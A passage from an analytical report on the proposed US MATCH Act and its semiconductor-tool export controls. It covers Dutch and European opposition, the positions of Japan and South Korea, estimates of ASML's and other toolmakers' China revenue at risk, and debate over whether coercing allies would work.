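The Dutch position hardened in November, as Congress moved towards passing the MATCH Act as part of the defence bill. In a statement that Stanciuc reported on 18 November, a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson invoked the principle that each country sets its own export rules, and said that extraterritorial measures "run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners".

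A week later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to prevent the bill's passage. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for the remark. It adds that a joint declaration by Berendsen and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, reaffirmed the importance of Dutch-Chinese consultations on export controls. Berendsen raised the same objection the Dutch had made in Washington.

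Sjoerdsma made his fullest public case against the bill in parliament on 26 November. He said it went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage, according to Stan. He warned that it would also hurt the chip industries of other European countries.

He also said the government's first priority was to separate the MATCH Act from the defence bill, because attaching it had made the act much more likely to pass soon (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026).

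Removing the MATCH Act from the defence bill was a realistic goal, because it would take only a decision by the negotiators, and no member of Congress would have to vote publicly against a measure aimed at China. Defeating the whole bill would be close to impossible, because Congress passes one every year.

The lower house of the Dutch parliament joined the campaign on the day of Sjoerdsma's speech, calling on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). That wording leaves room for a version the Dutch could accept.

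In a revised motion on 27 November, ten members of the lower house asked the cabinet to press the European Commission for a public statement against the bill's extraterritorial provisions. They argued that those provisions would harm the Dutch and European chip industries, reduce Europe's strategic autonomy and possibly damage its national security.

The Dutch lower house then wrote directly to members of Congress. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (3 December 2026) notes that the Dutch parliament rarely addresses another country's legislature so directly. In the letter, the lower house argued that the United States risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

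Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposed restrictions "extremely unwise" while appearing with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on 2 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) reports. He also said he would discuss the bill with the American side at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Chen. On 4 December he announced the cabinet would also write to Congress, as parliament had done, Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports.

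The campaign has not achieved its main aim. Tim Scott endorsed the three chip measures on 3 December, the day Dutch media reported parliament's letter. The Dutch may have had more influence on the rules for servicing, which lawmakers softened in April and negotiators had reportedly softened again by December. But ASML also had reasons to lobby for those changes, and nothing published so far shows whose arguments persuaded the negotiators.

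### Asking Washington not to enforce the act

Sjoerdsma also told parliament that if the bill passed, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it". Under the House bill, agencies "shall issue" controls if allies miss the deadline, so an administration could not openly ignore that requirement without breaking the law.

The US government would still have many ways to be lenient with the Netherlands, such as granting a waiver or accepting that Dutch rules have "the same practical effect" as American ones.

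The request might also be well received, because the White House reportedly opposes the bill. If it does, the Dutch government and the Trump administration want much the same thing from Congress, though possibly for different reasons.

Lenient enforcement would give the Netherlands only limited protection. If Congress enacted the House bill around New Year, it would expire about three years after President Trump's term ends, and the Senate bill has no expiry date. A later president could therefore start enforcing rules that Trump had neglected, and ASML would have to plan for that.

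### The Dutch arguments and the sponsors' answers

The bill's sponsors made most of their case in April, so their answers address the allies' general position and do not directly reply to what Dutch ministers said in November.

The main Dutch objection is that Washington would be deciding Dutch export policy. The bill's sponsors tried to address this by giving allies 150 days to write their own rules before any American controls apply. They also argue that allies have already had enough time to act.

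That answer only partly meets the objection. The Netherlands could choose the legal form of its controls, but American officials would decide whether they were strict enough. On the other hand, the Dutch are partly defending an exemption from existing American rules, and BIS could withdraw that exemption without a new law.

In written answers, Sjoerdsma said that under the EU's dual-use regulation, Dutch controls are neutral between countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and "export control is not an export ban". The Act's sponsors want licences refused because a licence requirement does little to slow China if officials keep approving sales.

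The regulation makes automatic refusal legally risky. But it also lets a member state single out destinations, so keeping Dutch controls neutral between countries is a political choice.

The act's sponsors respond to complaints about lost sales by saying that American toolmakers already have to refuse some of this business. That is a weak reply to the Netherlands, because few of ASML's orders would otherwise have gone to an American firm.

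In his answers, Sjoerdsma describes national security as decisive in export control, which limits how far the Dutch can press this objection. By that standard, lost revenue would not justify refusing a control that the government considered necessary for security. The economic argument is stronger against controls whose security benefit is doubtful, such as restrictions on a plant that makes chips for household appliances.

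The Dutch government fears that the bill would speed up the development of China's chip industry, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and the Dutch parliament's letter makes a similar point about the American lead. The bill's sponsors say it covers tools China cannot build itself. Both could be right over different periods, because restrictions could hold back Chinese chip plants for years while giving Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML.

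Critics cited by IO+ complain that the bill targets ASML while American companies such as Nvidia still sell advanced AI chips to China, with some restrictions. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, Dutch and German members of the European Parliament, argue that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology.

The complaint would lose much of its force if the whole defence-bill package passed, because the package would also ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months. The complaint would become stronger if negotiators kept the MATCH Act but dropped the chip ban, as they did with a different chip measure that Nvidia opposed in 2025.

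### The European Commission and other EU governments

EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on 30 November after the Netherlands asked for European support. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that he had "serious concerns" about the bill as Congress was then discussing it. In their motion three days earlier, the Dutch lawmakers had asked the Commission for a public rejection, and his remarks came close to one. *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, describes them as a warning to the United States against coercive measures.

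Several ministers also raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who joined the meeting by video. Greer negotiates trade agreements for the president but does not run export controls or vote on the defence bill, so the ministers could at most hope he would pass on their message.

Šefčovič also argued that the EU and its member states already have effective export controls. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports his claim that there was "no leakage". He offered closer coordination with the United States if the two sides dealt with each other as equals.

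ASML's large sales to Chinese companies on US restricted lists, which the sponsors would point to, do not contradict Šefčovič. "Leakage" usually means that goods reach a buyer or use that the rules forbid, and the House Select Committee on the CCP, which counted the sales, did not allege that ASML had broken any law.

The sponsors object mainly to sales that Dutch law allows. Better enforcement of existing European rules would not stop those sales, so the objection stands even if the claim of "no leakage" is true. The main disagreement is over which Chinese plants should be allowed to buy the machines.

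**France** has no toolmaker as important as ASML, but it has been among the Netherlands' most visible supporters. Trade minister Nicolas Forissier said after the November meeting that France was worried and would wait to see what Congress decided. Two days later in Paris, Macron did not name the United States but said that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure", as Chen reports.

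**Germany** has a direct as well as a political interest in the bill because two of ASML's main suppliers, the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, are German. Zeiss has criticised the bill. Germany could also face its own deadline if US agencies put Zeiss's optics on the equipment list. It has supported the Dutch in Brussels, but that does not show how it would respond to such a deadline.

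### Possible European countermeasures

European officials have hinted at countermeasures without specifying any. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is considering a response. According to Chen, Forissier told Bloomberg that "all European Union instruments remain available", but that France would not "react impulsively". Sjoerdsma refused in June to speculate about particular instruments, but by 30 November he was saying that a joint European response would be important if the bill passed.

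The EU's 2023 anti-coercion regulation is one instrument that fits the situation. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. The MATCH Act comes close to that definition because it would threaten trade restrictions unless the Netherlands changed its export controls. The United States would probably reply that the bill protects its national security and that the EU says it shares this goal.

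The regulation lets the EU respond with measures such as tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and restrictions on services. But the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. Member states then vote on whether coercion has taken place, and the Commission must seek a negotiated solution before it retaliates. Even if the Commission opened a case on the day the MATCH Act became law, the allies' 150-day deadline could easily pass before the EU could retaliate.

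The threat might still be useful before then, because the EU could start the procedure before the American controls take effect. It would also carry a risk for ASML, the company the EU wanted to protect, because ASML depends on American parts and a trade dispute could make those harder to get.

### Japan

The Japanese government's view of the bill is unclear. Accounts of the Dutch campaign name only European governments as supporters, but Japan may have objected privately.

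The Dutch government has said little publicly about its diplomacy on the bill. In April, Hoogeveen asked whether the Netherlands was discussing it with Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the European Commission. Sjoerdsma confirmed contact with other countries that make chip technology but did not name them, and said the content was confidential.

Tokyo Electron would lose sales and service work in China if Japan matched the American controls. The bill's sponsors complain that allied firms take business from American ones, and that complaint applies most strongly to Tokyo Electron. Japan would therefore find it harder than the Netherlands to argue that the bill ignores competition.

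Japan also has to consider its already poor relations with China, which worsened in November 2025 when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Beijing has since restricted exports of items with military uses to Japanese firms.

In September 2026 China added a requirement for deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to lay down thin films, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). China said Japanese firms were selling the chemical at unfairly low prices and called the measure provisional. Minoru Kihara, the Japanese government's chief spokesperson, protested and said Tokyo would "respond appropriately".

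The dispute is unrelated to the MATCH Act, but it shows that China is willing to use trade measures against Japanese chip suppliers, even when Japan hasn't tightened its controls on tools. China could impose more such measures if Japan banned repairs to machines in Chinese plants, though forgoing the ban would not guarantee that Japan avoids them. The Senate bill provides no money for incentives, so Japan would have to negotiate separately for help with the cost of Chinese retaliation.

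Dutch resistance could create another problem for Japan. Under the House texts, if Japan met the deadline and the Netherlands did not, Tokyo Electron's engineers would still need American licences to service tools at covered facilities. Under the Senate bill, each ally would be assessed separately, which would be better for a Japanese government that intended to comply.

### South Korea

The bill would affect South Korea in two ways. The country makes chipmaking tools, so it could have to restrict its exports of them. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory-chip plants in China that buy and maintain tools from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

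The South Korean government's position on the bill is as hard to establish as Japan's. Nam (2026), in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*, reports that the bill could pressure Seoul to restrict exports of tools to China, but this does not indicate how Seoul would react.

Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, South Korea is not on BIS's list of exempt countries, so a South Korean company may already need an American licence to send certain advanced tools to China. South Korean exporters may therefore already face what the Dutch have complained about, which is American law applying to another country's exports.

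The bill's exception for foreign-owned plants matters more to South Korea than to any other ally. Samsung makes storage memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has plants in Wuxi and Dalian. The exception is also the sponsors' best answer to South Korean concerns, since it separates these plants from Chinese-owned ones. Under the original House bill, it would cover some of what SK Hynix needs to do and leave out the rest:

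| What SK Hynix might want to do in China | Treatment under the original House bill |
|---|---|
| Import a tool for a plant that existed when the bill became law | The exception applies |
| Have ASML repair a machine in that plant | The exception does not mention servicing, so officials might have to refuse a licence |
| Add a new production line to that plant | The bill doesn't say |
| Build a new plant | No exception |

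The gap on servicing could undo much of the benefit, because chipmakers will not want to buy a lithography machine for a memory plant if they can import it but cannot have it repaired. Negotiators reportedly agreed on a softer servicing rule by December, which would reduce this problem by allowing BIS to license the servicing.

The exception requires both the plant's owner and its ultimate parent to be headquartered outside China, but Samsung and SK Hynix run their plants there through subsidiaries registered in China. A strict reading might therefore exclude those plants from an exception that Congress plainly meant for them. Officials could avoid this by treating the South Korean parent as the owner, but it would be safer for Congress to specify this in the Act.

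Nam wrote in November that the draft exempted some exports to existing foreign-owned plants. The version in the defence bill is therefore likely to contain some exception, though its details could differ from those in the table.

An exception in the bill would limit only the new restrictions that the bill orders. BIS would keep its existing powers over exports to plants in China and could still refuse approval, so the exception would not prevent the kind of trouble SK Hynix has already had. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm struggled to get American approval to ship equipment to the Dalian plant. Solidigm has since scrapped plans to invest about $45 billion in two memory plants in New York.

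South Korean companies could also gain from the bill. In *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, an article in the South Korean outlet Newsway, 고 (2026) expects difficulties for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, particularly when they need to upgrade their production processes. But 고 also reports an argument that the controls would slow the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and so help the South Korean firms keep their market power.

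South Korean companies hold more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the working memory in computers, and make 51% of sales of NAND storage memory, according to a US trade finding that Lee cites. The original House bill and the Senate bill would restrict every plant run by the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, making it harder for them to take market share from South Korean companies. That benefit would be smaller if CXMT and YMTC had already stockpiled machines. IO+ reports that they have bought enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. If so, restrictions on servicing would affect them sooner than a ban on sales.

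South Korea also has trade disputes with the United States. The Trump administration is threatening higher tariffs on Samsung and SK Hynix unless they make more chips in the United States, and the US Trade Representative has proposed extra duties of up to 25% on South Korean products. These threats give South Korea a reason to avoid another dispute, but could also give it a reason to ask for something in return for tighter controls, such as lower tariffs or dependable approvals for its chipmakers' plants in China.

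## What have the toolmakers said, and what do they stand to lose?

ASML opposes the MATCH Act and probably has more to lose from it than any other allied toolmaker. The bill could stop sales to China that brought in roughly €5.5 billion to €9.8 billion in 2025, or 17 to 30% of the company's revenue. The sponsors expect Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to benefit if foreign competitors face the same controls, but these American firms earned $19 billion in China that year and could lose some of it.

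### What ASML earns in China

China accounted for about 30% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site that cites the company's annual report. That is about €9.8 billion. The table compares that with worldwide figures from the annual report's *Financial performance* chapter and half-year figures from ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026).

| € billion | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
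|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, worldwide | 24.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| Servicing and upgrades, worldwide | 8.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| All sales, worldwide | 32.7 | 15.4 | 18.1 |
| All sales in China | About 9.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| China's share | About 30% | 24% | 16% |

The half-year accounts do not split Chinese revenue between machines and servicing, but a rough split is possible for 2025. China bought 33% of ASML's machines by value that year, down from 41% in 2024, according to the investment research firm Zacks. That comes to €8.1 billion, which leaves about €1.7 billion of Chinese revenue from servicing and upgrades. The usual press estimate of service revenue is lower, at $1 billion to $1.5 billion (about €0.9 billion to €1.3 billion), as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports.

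ASML had expected its Chinese business to shrink even without the bill. It says it "underserved" China before 2022 and then spent several years working through a backlog of orders, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) reports that the company forecast in January 2026 that China would fall to about 20% of its sales that year.

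Since then ASML has raised its 2026 sales forecast and kept China's expected share the same. In January it expected sales of €34–39 billion. It raised the range to €36–40 billion in April (ASML, 2026) and to €44–45 billion by October, with China still at around 20% (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). That implies about €9 billion in sales from China, up from €6.8–7.8 billion under the January forecast.

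If that forecast is right, ASML will sell about €6 billion of goods and services in China in the second half of 2026, twice as much as in the first. Even if "around 20%" means 18%, the second-half figure would be above €5 billion. ASML sold 40 immersion machines worldwide in the first half and plans to match last year's total of 131, so it would sell about 90 in the second.

Those numbers would fit a rush by Chinese buyers to get machines before Congress acts, but they do not prove one. ASML's executives attribute the company's growth to demand for AI chips across the industry. When the company discussed its record €11.7 billion in third-quarter sales in October, it did not break them down by region.

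### How much the bill could cost ASML

The €9.8 billion in revenue excludes sales that governments already block, such as those of EUV machines, for which the bill would change nothing. The loss would depend on how much business that is legal today became illegal, either because the Netherlands matched the American controls or because the United States imposed them.

The largest part is immersion machines. ASML doesn't publish their sales in China, but its worldwide figures put limits on the number:

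1. China bought no EUV machines, so its €8.1 billion went on other types. ASML (2025) reports worldwide sales of €12.9 billion for those types.
2. Immersion machines made up €10.3 billion of that, or 80%. If Chinese buyers chose the same mix as everyone else, they spent about €6.5 billion on immersion machines.
3. ASML sold only €2.6 billion of the remaining types worldwide. Even if China had bought all of them, it would still have spent €5.5 billion on immersion machines.

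The middle figure means China took 63% of ASML's immersion sales by value in 2025. This is plausible because the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China took 70% of the machines in fiscal 2024, and China's share of ASML's business has fallen since.

| Sales in China | 2025 revenue | Rules today | Under the original House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | None | Dutch government blocks them | No change |
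| Immersion machines | About €6.5 billion | Most need a Dutch licence, which officials may grant | Refusal everywhere except existing foreign-owned plants |
| Other machines | About €1.6 billion | Mostly legal | Refusal for covered facilities, and everywhere for listed types |
| Servicing and upgrades | €0.9–1.7 billion | Mostly legal | Refusal at covered facilities |

How much of this ASML would lose depends on the final text and on how officials apply it. Three cases give a sense of the range:

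| Case | Assumption | Annual loss | Share of 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ASML loses only immersion sales, at the lowest possible figure | €5.5 billion | 17% |
| Middle | It loses €6.5 billion of immersion sales, half of its other machine sales and €1.3 billion of servicing | €8.6 billion | 26% |
| High | It loses all its Chinese revenue | €9.8 billion | 30% |

The version negotiators were reportedly discussing in December would allow licensed servicing, so the outcome is likely to fall between the low and middle cases. ASML assigns revenue to the country where the customer's plant is, so its Chinese sales include those to Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi. The bill's exception would protect some of these sales, so even the low case may be a little too high.

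IO+, drawing on the Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, estimates that a total of up to $9 billion (about €7.7 billion) is at risk. That is close to the middle case but below what ASML's forecast implies for 2026.

These figures do not subtract what ASML might earn by selling some of the machines elsewhere, where it could find buyers because it cannot meet current demand. The company plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in October that even this would not be enough for its customers.

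But on the 63% estimate, ASML sold about 83 immersion machines to China in 2025 and 48 to the rest of the world. Buyers elsewhere would have to take almost three times as many as they did that year to make up for losing all the Chinese orders. Much of the unmet demand is for EUV machines, which Chinese buyers could not have bought anyway. ASML would probably recover part of the loss, and more if the controls began later.

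### Servicing and contracts

Servicing brings in much less money than new machines, but it affects more of China's existing production. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that a ban on servicing would matter more than a ban on sales, because chipmaking tools degrade quickly. According to IO+, more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are now running in Chinese plants.

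A servicing ban would also leave ASML with obligations it could not meet. Its machines come with a 12-month warranty that covers labour and most parts, and the purchase price includes installation. If the House bill became law on 1 January 2027, the allies' deadline would be 31 May, and every machine delivered to China since the previous summer would still be under warranty then. ASML's engineers would also need to install any machine that arrived that week, and installation counts as servicing under the bill.

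Chinese customers could then ask for refunds or sue. Most of ASML's large purchase agreements require a down payment, so buyers waiting for machines would have claims too. IO+ reports that China could also impose heavy penalties under decrees from 2026 that punish foreign firms for dropping a contract because of another country's sanctions. Neither the lost revenue in the table nor the press estimates include these costs.

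Some service income would stop without any dispute. For certain light sources, ASML bills customers each month by the number of laser pulses fired, so a lithography machine that breaks down and stays broken generates no such fees.

### What ASML has said about the bill

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, criticised the bill when the company published its third-quarter results on 14 October. He hoped American politicians would also see, after the midterm elections, that it was a bad idea, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). That hope looks misplaced, because in December negotiators were still trying to put the measure in the defence bill.

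Dassen mainly argued that the bill could not realistically stop China's technological development. He also warned that it could lead Chinese companies to illegally copy Western technology faster. Stanciuc reports a related remark from the same month, that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster.

He also objected that the United States was asking for limits on eleven-year-old technology while China imports considerable quantities of 3 and 4 nm chips. His point was that Chinese companies can already buy better chips than these machines would let them make.

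The age of the machines is a weak argument on its own, since even the NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips and the bill also covers newer models. The comparison with imported chips is stronger, but governments can cut off imports, and the sponsors want to limit what China can produce when that happens.

According to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), Fouquet did not see China's lithography firms as a threat to ASML, and said in October that they had made no significant progress and lacked motivation.

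The two executives' remarks are compatible. Chinese firms may lack motivation because their customers can still buy from ASML, and a ban would change that. But Fouquet's assessment also supports the sponsors' claim that China cannot build these machines itself.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, thinks ASML will lose the Chinese market with or without the bill. According to IO+, he told Het Financieele Dagblad that China would develop a domestic industry with the help of ASML's machines and eventually drive out ASML and other suppliers. On that view, the bill would cost ASML a few years of sales. ASML's interest in those sales is a reason to treat its forecasts about Chinese toolmakers with some caution, but not to dismiss them.

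ASML's shares fell in early trading after the bill was introduced in April, according to a Reuters report cited by Manufacturing Dive. At that point, the bill still required officials to refuse every servicing licence for covered facilities.

### Japanese toolmakers

Tokyo Electron's exposure is harder to estimate. The best starting point is the $1.23 billion of tools it sold in fiscal 2024 to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list. That figure probably understates what the original House bill would put at risk, because the bill would also cover the company's repair work and its sales to advanced plants owned by unlisted companies. However, some of the buyers were on a list that covers only investment, and the bill might not cover them.

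Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron would lose little directly from a ban limited to immersion machines. Its sales of etching, deposition and cleaning tools are at risk mainly from restrictions on particular buyers. The House committee text lists fewer Chinese companies, which helps Tokyo Electron a good deal because it could keep supplying Hua Hong's plants for older chips.

Nikon's position is closer to ASML's because it also makes immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists Nikon's NSR-S631E among the machines that the countrywide ban would cover. Nikon has far less to lose overall, because ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. If both Japan and the Netherlands matched the American controls, neither company would benefit commercially from the ban on the other.

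Canon makes lithography machines for less demanding work and does not sell immersion models. Screen makes machines that clean wafers between steps. Both could keep supplying most Chinese plants that make older chips, unless US agencies put their tools on the equipment list. They would lose sales to covered facilities such as SMIC's and, under the original House bill, to Hua Hong as well.

### South Korean and German suppliers

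South Korean toolmakers could keep shipping to Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants in China under the exception for foreign owners. But they would lose sales of covered tools to CXMT and YMTC, the Chinese memory makers with the most reason to expand.

The bill would affect Zeiss mostly through ASML. Every ASML immersion machine contains Zeiss lenses, so Zeiss would lose an order only if ASML lost a sale and found no other buyer. ASML was also owed about €2 billion in loans at the end of June 2026, mostly by Zeiss's chip optics business.

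Direct sales of spare optics to Chinese plants would also be lost if US agencies listed them. Trumpf, ASML's other large German supplier, stands to lose less from the bill itself because its lasers power EUV machines, which China cannot buy. Both companies would suffer if a trade dispute between Europe and the United States interrupted ASML's production.

### The American toolmakers

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had a combined $19 billion in revenue from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. This suggests that they supply much of the Chinese market from factories in other countries. Moving production abroad would not protect those sales under the bill, because the tools contain American technology.

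American toolmakers would gain something from the equal treatment the sponsors promise. Tokyo Electron could no longer fund research with sales to SMIC, or build a relationship with a customer that Lam Research has to refuse.

But equal treatment would not give American toolmakers the orders that Tokyo Electron lost. If Japan barred its toolmakers from supplying SMIC, American firms would be under the same ban, so the orders would go to a Chinese toolmaker or go unfilled. American firms would improve their position relative to their competitors but still lose money.

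If the bill cost the three American companies 10% of their Chinese revenue, they would lose $1.9 billion a year, more than Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2024 sales to Chinese companies already on a US list.

The bill could cost the American companies money in three ways:

- It would put more of their own tools under countrywide controls, whatever the allies did. In the original House bill, these include tools that BIS had moved to looser controls in 2024.
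- It would stop them supplying covered facilities, including Hua Hong's plants for older chips in the original text.
- It would reduce demand for tools that remained legal. A plant that cannot get lithography machines has little reason to buy more etching tools, so a ban aimed at ASML would also cost Lam Research and Applied Materials some orders.

Tom's Hardware points out that the bill would also make relief harder to get, because only Congress could relax controls written into statute. For American companies, that makes the bill worse than a BIS regulation with the same content.

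American companies already face penalties for breaking the existing rules. Manufacturing Dive reports that the Commerce Department fined Applied Materials in the months before the bill was introduced, in a case related to sales to China. Foreign competitors that broke the new controls would face enforcement by the same department.

### Lobbying and changes to the bill

Tom's Hardware expected equipment makers that earn at least 30% of their revenue in China to lobby hard against the bill. Parts of the technology industry were still lobbying against it in late November.

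The amendments are a better guide to what the toolmakers wanted than their public statements. The revised draft of 16 April changed two provisions that had drawn significant opposition, according to Tom's Hardware. It dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, a market that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate, and softened the presumption that officials would deny licences to service machines at covered facilities. The article does not name the opponents, but Lam, Tokyo Electron and ASML had the most to gain from the changes.

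BIS already restricts cryogenic etching tools for advanced plants, so Lam Research gained from the change only by keeping the right to sell them to less advanced ones. Tokyo Electron may have gained more, since Japanese exports are exempt from most of those US rules, though it would still need any licence that Japan requires.

The House committee text made further changes that suit American firms, by shortening the mandatory equipment list and adding the clause on unilateral controls.

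ASML got much less relief, because both the April revision and the House committee text kept the ban on immersion machines, which accounts for about three-quarters of the loss in the middle case. Dassen was still criticising the bill six months after lawmakers softened the servicing rules, so that change evidently did not settle ASML's objection. His complaint about eleven-year-old technology is about the machines themselves.

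American and Dutch toolmakers want different things from the final negotiations. Applied Materials and Lam Research could accept a short list of controlled equipment that is strict on lithography, although they would lose some related orders. A short list headed by immersion lithography machines would hurt ASML nearly as much as a long one.

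## Would the threat bring allies into line?

The threat would probably lead the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more tools, because both have followed American rules before and both can do so by regulation. It is less likely to make them stop repair work in Chinese plants. Their compliance would probably slow China in lithography for at least several years. It would have much less effect in etching and deposition, because Chinese toolmakers already supply a large share of what Chinese plants buy.

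### The case for a deadline

Supporters of the bill think the US has tried persuasion long enough. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the allies' slow response to the US controls of October 2022 gave Chinese firms time to stockpile, and that the rules the allies adopted still left gaps. It fears a "worst of both worlds", in which China gets the tools anyway and American firms lose the sales.

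A deadline in law could also make the American threat more believable. A president who threatens an ally can drop the threat in return for something else, such as a trade deal. The House bill would require officials to act, which is why the think tank calls the threat a "credible commitment".

That argument depends on whether officials are willing to carry out the law. The White House reportedly opposes the bill, and the bill leaves officials several ways to be lenient. ChinaTalk, which leans towards supporting the bill, doubts that it would be an "air-tight handcuff" on an administration that likes making deals. An ally that expects lenient enforcement has less reason to hurry, though it would have to consider what the next president might do.

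Some of the bill's support is commercial. Trivium China's *Micron backs US bill targeting China memory rivals* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Micron, the American memory maker, has been a driving force behind the bill. Micron competes with CXMT and YMTC, two of the bill's main targets. Its commercial interest gives allies a reason to doubt that the bill is only about security, though it has no bearing on whether a deadline would work.

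### The case against coercion

CSIS objects that the bill is "a mandate rather than a partnership". Its analysts note that the Netherlands and Japan have often restricted their toolmakers discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. A public American deadline would make discretion much harder.

Coercion could also make allies less willing to help the United States enforce its controls. According to ChinaTalk, the Dutch and Japanese governments have quietly accepted that Washington may use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries. BIS would need more such help under the MATCH Act, because it cannot inspect a Dutch company's offices by itself. Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai said American pressure has already made allies' cooperation harder to secure. He was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, but the EU's trade commissioner made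 a similar point when he offered closer coordination only "on an equal footing".

ChinaTalk cites a case from 1982 in which coercion failed. President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act differs from the pipeline dispute because Washington has negotiated with these allies for years and the bill threatens particular companies, while the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security. The Dutch government rejects that distinction. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, called opposition to the bill "a matter of national interest", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). ChinaTalk predicted in June that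 allies would care less about export rules than about American threats to annex Greenland. That may still be true, but European opposition has since spread well beyond the Netherlands.

Another objection, raised by CSIS, is that a legal mandate would leave the administration less room to bargain in its talks with China. ChinaTalk sees this limit as an advantage, because it would stop China from extracting concessions on chipmaking tools. It compares the bill to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept American arms sales to Taiwan out of negotiations after President Carter withdrew recognition.

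The limit is harder to defend in talks with the allies. A US negotiator might want to accept looser Dutch controls on repairs, which the Dutch government has little power to restrict, in exchange for tight controls on machines. That deal would not meet the test in the original House bill. The softer servicing rule in the defence-bill version could allow it.

Toolmakers might also respond by removing American parts from their machines. Ma Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Chen that measures like the bill could lead to competing supply chains and standards. Removing American parts would be slow for ASML and would achieve little, because the chips in its machines would still bring them under US authority. A small supplier of simple mechanical parts could escape American jurisdiction more easily, and would have more reason to try.

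### Could allies tell Beijing they had no choice?

An ally under an American ultimatum could tell China that it had no choice. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about the US administration, which could blame Congress. It quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told lawmakers it was "very useful" in talks with China to be able to refer matters to Congress. The newsletter also says the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which tied Soviet trade benefits to emigration, caused little backlash because it came from Congress. That example is weak, since the Soviet Union responded by abandoning its trade agreement with the United States.

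Chinese reactions to earlier Dutch decisions give a more direct test, and the evidence is mixed. In September 2024 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i immersion machines, which the United States had restricted unilaterally the year before. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing Washington of trying to "coerce certain countries", the South China Morning Post reported. In that case, US pressure spared the Dutch some of the blame.

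American pressure gave the Dutch less of an excuse with China over servicing. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to service machines in China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times then threatened trade restrictions against the Netherlands if it followed "Washington's order", according to Asia Times. The newspaper plainly believed that the Dutch were under American pressure but still held them responsible.

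The case of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, is also discouraging. According to CSIS, the Dutch government took control of the company in 2025 partly because of American pressure. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

### How China could retaliate

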